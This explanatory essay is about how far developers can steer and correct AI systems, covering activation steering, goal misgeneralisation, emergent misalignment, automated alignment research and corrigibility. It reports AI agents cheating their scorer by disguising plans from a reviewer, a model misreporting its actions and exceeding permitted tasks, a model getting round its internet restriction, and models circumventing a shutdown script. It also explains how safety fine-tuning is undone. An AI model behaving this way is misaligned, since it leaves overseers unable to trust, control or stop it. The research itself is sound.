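Vafa and colleagues call the first part the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. To measure only the steerability gap, they had a model produce an output and then asked people to make the same model produce it again. This ensured that the model could produce the target.

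For language models, the target was a news headline that the model had rewritten in a particular style. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to write a prompt that would turn the original into the rewrite. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, other people judged the results and were "very satisfied" only 17 per cent of the time. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first in only about half the cases, no better than chance.

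The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because participants could not use words from the target headline unless the original also contained them. Users who know exactly which headline they want can type it, but those with only a tone in mind are in much the same position as the participants. The study of language models was also small, with 118 headlines, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

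A larger study of ten image generators suggests why repeated attempts help so little. In 62 per cent of cases, participants' fifth image was closer to the target than their first. Vafa and colleagues then had a language model reword the participants' first prompts without showing it the target or any of the images. Given as many tries as the participants, the model achieved 52 per cent of their improvement. So about half of what looked like learning may have come from trying several prompts, one of which happened to work better.

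Participants did better when they chose between variations of an image instead of rewriting a prompt. A program had learned how different to make the variations. The last image was closer to the target than the first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who rewrote prompts for the same model. How well people can steer a model therefore depends both on the range of images it can produce and on whether they can foresee, or at least compare, the effects of their input.

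### Adding a vector

Developers can also bypass the prompt and act on a model's internal activity. As a model processes each token, its layers pass on a long list of numbers, the activations. In activation steering, a developer adds another list, the steering vector v, at a chosen layer while the model runs:

new activations = activations + b·v

The number b sets the strength of the steering. The weights don't change, but adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as building the constant b·v into that layer. As with rewiring the fan, people can describe this either as an input or as a change to the rule.

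Contrastive activation addition is a common way to find a vector. To steer a model towards honesty, for example, a developer might collect pairs of honest and dishonest answers, record the activations for each and average the differences. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), early successes with honesty, harmlessness and refusal suggested that each trait roughly corresponds to one direction in the model's activations. But later studies found that the effect varied with the trait, the wording of the prompt, the examples and the layer, and that it could weaken on texts unlike those used to compute the vector.

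*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of this variation to pairs whose differences point in different directions. Suppose each difference had two numbers instead of thousands. If the pairs for one trait differ by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and those for another by (1, 2) and (1, −2), both traits get the same steering vector, the average (1, 0). Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the steering vector for the first trait but only 0.45 for the second, so the vector represents neither of the second trait's pairs well.

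In the paper's experiments, steering had larger effects and pushed the model the wrong way less often when the vectors from a trait's examples pointed in similar directions. Differences in the vectors' size mattered much less. Developers can calculate this agreement before they steer the model, which should help them avoid some bad vectors. But if the examples point in many directions, no single vector will fit them all, and making it stronger won't help.

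### Models that return to the question

The strength of the steering also has to be right. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that weak steering did almost nothing and very strong steering produced repetitive nonsense. At strengths in between, one model sometimes went off topic, then stopped and returned to the user's question even though the steering continued.

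The researchers gave five models 38 "explain how" prompts on everyday and academic subjects and steered each answer towards something irrelevant. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. For each feature, they chose a steering strength at which first attempts would average about 30 out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the answer explicitly started again.

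In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still included an odd reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering was still having an effect.

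Such recoveries were rare. The main figures for Llama-3.3-70B are:

| Condition | Answers that restarted | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 chosen features disabled | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

In the four smaller models, fewer than 1 per cent of answers restarted and improved. The final version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, keeps the figure of 3.8 per cent from an earlier version but is more precise about the effect of disabling features. Restarts fell by 25 per cent and successful recoveries by 27 per cent, whereas an earlier abstract by McKenzie and colleagues gave 25 per cent as the fall in successful recoveries.

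McKenzie and colleagues chose the 26 features by comparing the model's activity when questions were paired with their correct answers and when they were paired with answers to other questions. Disabling random features that were equally active did not reduce recoveries, so the chosen features seem to contribute. Their role is less clear, because about half were more active when the answer was off topic, yet disabling either these features or the rest reduced recoveries on a new set of questions. The researchers therefore don't claim to have found a part of the model that monitors its own output.

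They also can't tell whether size explains the difference between models, because they tested only one model with 70 billion weights, and it differs from the others in training as well as size. Their method doesn't count answers that drift back to the topic with no explicit mention of the change. They tried a second scoring method to catch these cases, but didn't rely on it because it gave high recovery scores to answers that a human checker rated much lower.

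### Resistance or error correction?

Powers's volunteer would bring the knot back over the dot in the same way whether the demonstrator or the wind had moved it, because this error correction doesn't depend on what caused the error. A model would show a stronger kind of resistance if it responded to the cause, for example by detecting that someone was altering its activity and counteracting that specifically, or by protecting an aim from people trying to change it.

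McKenzie and colleagues tested whether restarts depend on steering. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that steering had sent off topic and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts succeeded. In a comparable set of steered answers, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful, as one would expect if steering partly disables error correction.

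What happens after a restart is harder to explain. Having just written several sentences on the right topic might keep a model there. To measure this effect, the researchers took 447 recoveries and scored the relevance of three kinds of text that the model wrote under steering. Text with nothing on topic before it scored 8.7, text that continued a supplied on-topic beginning as long as the model's own correction scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5.

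Recent on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the model's own correction gives it better context than a passage written without steering, or because some internal process counteracts the vector. The comparison may also overstate the difference, because the researchers started with cases already counted as recoveries, while the other continuations could succeed or fail.

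The experiments show fairly weak error correction. The volunteer with a gain of 100 cancelled 99 per cent of the demonstrator's pull, whereas fewer than one in ten of the steered answers restarted. An explicit instruction to return to the topic made successful recoveries almost four times as common. In that condition, two outside influences act on the model at once, and a user's prompt partly counteracts a developer's vector. This counteraction requires no aim in the model beyond continuing the text as it was trained to.

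Even weak error correction can matter to developers. It might protect a model against someone tampering with its activity, but it might equally undo steering they added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues write that the model can't distinguish the two. They steered only towards irrelevant topics, so they don't know how often a model would recover from a vector that pushed it towards honesty or harmful content. If it recovered much more often from one than the other, even when both disrupted its answers equally, that would be better evidence of resistance in the stronger sense.

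## Does training determine how an AI system behaves?

A language model's developers can rewrite its weights as well as prompt it or add vectors to its activity. Biologists can't rewrite a cell this way and have to take it largely as they find it. Maturana's outside agent acts on a system that already has a structure, but developers write the whole structure themselves and can reproduce it exactly by copying a file.

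Developers don't know which weights would produce the behaviour they want, so they leave the choice to a training procedure. A program runs the model on examples the developers have chosen, scores its outputs by criteria they set, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. It repeats this until the scores are high. How much control this gives the developers depends on whether good scores on the examples determine what the model does on all other inputs.

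### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a neural network reads ten yes-or-no facts about a loan application and answers yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications. If training gets it to answer 1,000 of them correctly, it could still answer yes or no to each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ different rules, about 16.8 million, fit the training data perfectly. Networks learn some of these rules much more easily than others. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases, and a developer has to hope that they favour the rule she wants.

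In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The agent became good at this. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

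"Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the scores could not favour either. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A player heading right often hits the coin in passing, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

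The rule "go to the wall" also fits the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned it, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, a second component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Two parts of the same system had learned different rules from the same rewards, and neither rule was the intended one.

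Langosco and colleagues define what it means for such an agent to have a goal by comparing two explanations of its path. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward, or it comes from a device following an arbitrary policy. If the first explanation makes the path more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation. In a simple grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading competently for the wrong square was goal-directed, the same as for one that reached the right square. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the comparison is more a definition than a usable test.

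Small changes in training fixed the coin problem. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner of a maze needed more variation. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

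Developers can add such examples only if they think of the difference. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in the training had established whether colour or shape mattered, and the developers may not have decided this themselves.

These agents were small and trained only on their game. A language model's training text includes material about coins and what people usually want with them, so it may be more likely to learn the intended rule, but it could also learn many more rules than these agents could.

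### What does a reward do?

In a common kind of reinforcement learning, the training program updates the weights after each action and its reward:

change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

An agent at a fork has a single weight w and goes right with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 it goes right half the time, and the slope of log P with respect to w is 0.5. If it goes right and receives a reward of 10, a step size of 0.1 raises w by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of going right increases to 0.62. The reward is only a multiplier in this update, so the agent doesn't need to receive it as an input or be able to represent it.

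The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and does not by itself give the system a goal. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin and got there by a computation that amounts to "go right", the reward strengthens "go right". On this view, a system trained on reward need not want reward. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point by comparing training with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about descendants.

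Critics replied that "do whatever scores highly" is also a rule. They argued that a system that understands how its trainers score it will do at least as well in training by following this rule as by trying to complete the task. It will do better whenever the scoring mistakenly rewards something else, so a long enough training run ought to favour the rule. Turner answered that training can strengthen only computations that occur, so it does not reinforce reward-seeking in an agent that has never considered its reward.

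That answer is fairly convincing for an agent that learns a game from nothing, but less so for language models, which have been trained on text that discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner later acknowledged. He had also limited his claim to certain algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that a broad range of algorithms do produce systems that optimise reward, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this happens.

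The two rules lead to different behaviour when the reward does not match the task, so a developer would have to look for different warning signs. A system that seeks reward will exploit mistakes in the scoring, and may score very well while doing something nobody wanted. The CoinRun agent failed in the opposite way, scoring badly in the test levels even though the scoring had no mistakes.

### Does fine-tuning wear off?

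Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on far fewer examples, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning is much easier to undo than pretraining.

The researchers split a fine-tuning set into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. They made 27 comparisons, using three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. In all 27, the training loss, a measure of error, was lower when later copies were trained on the answers of earlier ones.

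The size of the difference varied widely. In one comparison the losses were 0.2268 backwards and 0.3229 forwards, and in another they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Even a consistent difference doesn't prove that something pulls the model back, because the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

In a second, more telling experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They did the same with favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Models trained on more safe or favourable examples started out better, but they got worse faster when trained on the unsafe or unfavourable ones, and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first, then slowed and levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in models with more pretraining and, in a comparison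 of three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, in larger models.

Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a model as a program that compresses all its training texts together, and calculate how much worse it compresses each set when someone adds a little new data. Under their assumptions, the damage is inversely proportional to the size of the set:

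size of set 1 × damage to set 1 ≈ size of set 2 × damage to set 2

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares pretraining and fine-tuning to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same pull. Fine-tuning is the softer spring because it uses less data. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning set, training on new data should do about a thousand times as much damage to what the model learned in fine-tuning as to what it learned in pretraining.

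The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learns all the data at once, whereas real models learn one dataset after another. Ji and colleagues also say that cost prevented them from testing the effect systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. So the experiments show a pattern in a few fairly small models, and the theory offers a plausible explanation for it.

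A model stored on a disk doesn't change, however long it stays there. It returns to its earlier behaviour only if someone trains it further, so its pretrained state is unlike an attractor, which a system moves towards when left alone. "Resist" here means that training is easier in one direction than in the other, and it doesn't imply that the model has an aim. More generally, though, a model's existing preferences can affect how it responds to training.

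The finding mostly means that a company that keeps its weights secret should test a model again after every round of training. It is more serious for models that anyone can download. If a few hundred examples can undo safety training that took thousands, developers cannot rely on that training once the weights are public.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change much more than developers intend. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

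The coin problem helps explain this. "Write insecure code" fits the examples, but so does "answer as a malicious person would", and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may learn the second rule just as easily. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for something like this inside the models. Using sparse autoencoders, they compared internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features corresponding to misaligned characters. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, had the most influence on the misbehaviour and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. The effect also appeared after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training, so a failure of safety training can't be the whole cause.

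Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these features. In four models with public weights, they found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters from jailbreaks, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. By steering single features, they could cause as many as 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers to be misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that affected misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

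If the features were already there, training on the insecure code selected a malicious character that pretraining had supplied, rather than creating one, much as a few proteins can select a stem-cell state that a skin cell's own network sustains. The steering experiments are good evidence that the features cause the behaviour. The evidence about where the features came from is weaker, because finding documents that match a feature doesn't show that the feature would be missing without them.

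The model's state before fine-tuning also affects where the misbehaviour appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that the misbehaviour is broad but affects some questions far more than others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples alone therefore don't determine the result.

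### Remedies that can hide the problem

Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Stopping training earlier may prevent the damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models as they learned to write insecure code over 40 training steps. On average, they had acquired 93 per cent of the skill before any broader misalignment appeared. The paper reports that 71 per cent of cases could be avoided while losing no more than a tenth of the skill, though this is only five cases out of seven. In the worst of the seven, stopping in time would have meant losing a quarter of the skill.

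Those seven cases also show how much chance contributes. Two runs with the same model, Qwen3-235B, differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. One was still safe at step 24, while the other was safe only up to step 12. Zhang and colleagues changed the training schedule instead, and found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned.

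Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the bad examples during training and leave it out afterwards. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), such models very rarely misbehave under ordinary conditions. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brings the behaviour back. "You write insecure code" also does so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect.

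*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same weakness in three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless data in with the bad data, and fine-tuning on good examples afterwards. Each can produce a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves as broadly as an untreated one when the context resembles the original bad data. Similarly, the flatworms that looked normal after octanol showed their tendency to grow a second head only when Durant and colleagues cut them again.

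The remedies are still useful because they lower the overall rate of misbehaviour, and most conversations contain nothing like the trigger. But good behaviour on ordinary questions can't show that the malicious rule has gone, which qualifies the encouraging result about a few hundred harmless examples. Developers can test for the trigger context if they know what the bad data looked like, but otherwise they may never find it.

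### Training that corrects failures

The most extensive evidence that training can correct bad behaviour comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could do the correcting. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small models with public weights. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, here meaning giving way to a user's false belief.

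For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour, got back a score, and posted the result where the others could build on it. The score measured how much of the distance to perfection a method covered on each of three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

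A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. So a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be one third. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

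The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues then checked the results in several other ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that guided the search | Improvement on all ten failures |
| A further benchmark that the agents knew nothing about | Improvement on all ten failures |
| Petri, in which simulated adversarial conversations try to provoke the failure | Improvement on almost every failure and length of conversation |
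| The same methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains persisted |

When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The coin experiments would lead us to expect this, because many rules can satisfy one benchmark but few can satisfy several different benchmarks. Developers can therefore narrow down what a model learns without inspecting its weights, if their tests are varied enough.

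Of the methods, 74 per cent used the target model's own outputs as training material. For sycophancy, nearly all of them had the model generate answers that resisted the user's error and then trained it on those answers. The small models could evidently behave better already, and training made them do so more often, which is a large part of why half an hour was enough.

"Mitigate" is the right word for the results. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, they reported two figures for how much of the sycophancy gap the complete system closed, 23.3 and 29.4 per cent, so by that measure most of the problem remained.

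They also compared the agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together, the researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how well a method works. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

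In a smaller study, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent's result is impressive for so little data, but it was working towards that audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover much more than ten failures.

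A score can reward cheating. Chen and colleagues found that the agents themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection might do better.

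All of this depends on having a good test for the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many tasks on which people can't reliably judge the work. An automated researcher could then produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may not extend to such tasks. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Ji and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that they do.

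### The model that OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests, Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

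Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra had also become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for slacking off when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. The persistence and the risk may be connected. If training mostly rewards finished tasks, "keep going until it is done" and "keep going as far as you have permission" will often earn the same score, and the first is simpler. OpenAI has not said that this happened, and other causes are possible.

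The company could read and change every weight in Astra, yet it had to run the model to find out how it behaved. The tests came in time, before any customer used Astra, but tests at the end of training come too late for some problems. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way round the restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

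Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep Astra's base model and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If persistence and overstepping do come from one rule, rewarding only task completion would strengthen both, so the new training would also need tasks in which the model scores well only if it stops and asks.

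## Can an autonomous system be built to accept correction?

An AI system might carry on after its developers tell it to stop because, like a cell, it has to keep producing itself and so has something of its own to protect. Or it might only have a task that it can't finish if it is turned off. Biologists and philosophers in Varela's tradition have written mostly about the first reason, and AI safety researchers about the second.

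### Do AI systems have anything of their own to protect?

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who continued Varela's work on autonomy, apply his idea of closure to constraints, the structures that limit and channel what happens in an organism. An enzyme, for example, is a constraint because it favours one reaction over others. An organism's constraints renew one another, and it dies if they stop, so some events are good or bad for the organism itself in a way that nothing is for a thermostat.

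Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, concludes that AI systems have no goals of their own. People give an algorithm its instructions, data and computing environment, whereas a bacterium stays alive without being told to. Even a language model that learns from unlabelled text performs a task its makers defined. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production, but he says that no current AI system works this way and that making models larger won't change this.

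Jaeger is right that a language model doesn't make the chips it runs on. His claim that people always impose an algorithm's goals from outside is less secure, because the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin pursued something nobody had asked for. Jaeger could reply that the training procedure still came from outside the agent, but so did the natural selection that led bacteria to swim towards food.

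*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) argues that developers can configure an AI agent to maintain its own boundary and continuously rebuild itself, which it calls autopoiesis. A program that restores its own deleted files does something similar, but it depends on other people to power and repair its computer. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) treats autopoietic and allopoietic machines as mutually exclusive. Any system organised to produce text for customers would then not be autopoietic, though Varela allowed observers to describe the same system in both ways.

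In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) set separate conditions for autonomy, goal-directedness and agency. They count a system as autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up, as goal-directed if its activity favours its own survival, and as an agent if it also anticipates what may happen and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings. A language model on a rented server seems to fail the first condition, because technicians replace the parts that break. But López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think the origin of a system's purposes is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

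A definition of self-determination can also leave out self-maintenance. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) calls a system self-determining if its output changes at least two independent variables that make up the mechanism producing that output. A spam filter that uses each classification to adjust two of its own settings seems to qualify, but it would have no reason to prevent anyone from deleting it.

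Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, looked for autonomy in 50 software projects, including Linux, together with their developers. He tested whether a project's past structure helped to predict its developers' later activity, and whether their past activity helped to predict its later structure. Early on, activity predicted structure better than structure predicted activity. In mature projects the two were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.94. The result is fragile, since it weakened or reversed when he divided the projects' histories at certain other points. Gosme doesn't claim that the projects are alive. But if they are autonomous in his sense, autonomy is compatible with accepting correction, because Linux developers routinely fix one another's mistakes, though they also reject changes that don't fit.

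### Resistance without self-maintenance

A program can't book a flight after someone turns it off, so staying on helps it complete that task, as it would most others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such aims instrumentally convergent, because they are useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) stresses that this needs no built-in survival instinct. An agent that always chooses what best serves its goal may have a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if Jaeger is right that it lacks autonomy.

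The argument is weaker if an agent has several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that one of them may be respect for what people want, which can outweigh the benefit of staying on. He adds that arguments about existential risk depend on a stronger claim, that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would also prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have.

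Thorstad examines the most detailed experiment on the question, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and continued between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the figure at 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the model was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

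These models may just have been trying to finish the job they had been given. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that they could comply by asking for the next problem as usual. It also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system was going to replace them, which would be unlikely if they were trying to survive. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence about shutdown in a catastrophe, especially since it involved no harm and most of the resistance came from one model. That is fair, but developers would still want a stop command that works even when it is badly worded.

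Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show mathematically that resistance to shutdown is likely in situations unlike those in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. If a new situation offers one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those goals favour continuing. Thorstad objects that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. His objection succeeds against the assumption of equal likelihood, but a model may still extend what it has learned about shutdown in ways its developers don't want, as the CoinRun agent's failure illustrates.

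### Why the simple fixes fail

In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for an AI system that lets people correct it. Thorstad lists their four requirements:

- The system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or turn it off as it develops.

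An obvious way to meet the first requirement is to reward the system for shutting down. If a robot gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 for shutting down, it gains by blocking its shutdown button. If its designers raise the reward for shutting down to 12, it gains by pressing the button itself or by frightening someone into pressing it. More generally, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what happens without it, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what happens afterward.

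Designers could set both rewards to 10, an approach called utility indifference. The robot then has no reason to block the button, press it or keep it working. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would reduce the robot's reward by a hundredth of a point, the robot leaves it loose. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also objects that indifference doesn't make a system honest or ensure that other systems it builds will be corrigible.

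Another approach is to train the system on judgements of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers. In Constitutional AI, another model evaluates the answers against a written list of principles, the constitution. Nayebi objects that both methods combine everything into one score. A constitution can rank accepting correction above finishing the task, but adding the points together can override that ranking. If one answer gets 5 points for obedience and 2 for the task, and another gets 3 and 6, the less obedient answer has the higher total, 9 to 7.

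Nayebi also proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutting down gives no reward from then on, some disasters give a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. If the normal maximum is 1 and each step counts for nine-tenths of the one before, the agent can get at most 10 in total without tampering and more than 18 by tampering. The proof applies to agents that maximise the reward they will receive, which trained systems don't necessarily do.

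### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested building a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. In an earlier version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

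Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because that person allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad.

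Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. The calculation changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 3/7, about 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 2/11, about 18% |
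| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% |

In the first row, a robot facing a less reliable person switches itself off, since that is better than acting. In the other two rows, it bypasses the person. More generally, if p is the chance that the action is good, G the gain and L the loss, the robot prefers deferring to acting at once when

(1 − p) × L × (1 − e) > p × G × e

The left side is the loss the person is expected to prevent, and the right side is the gain the person is expected to block by mistake. The robot therefore accepts correction only while it expects the person's judgement to add something to its own. A robot that keeps learning what people want will defer to fewer and fewer of them, unless they become more reliable too.

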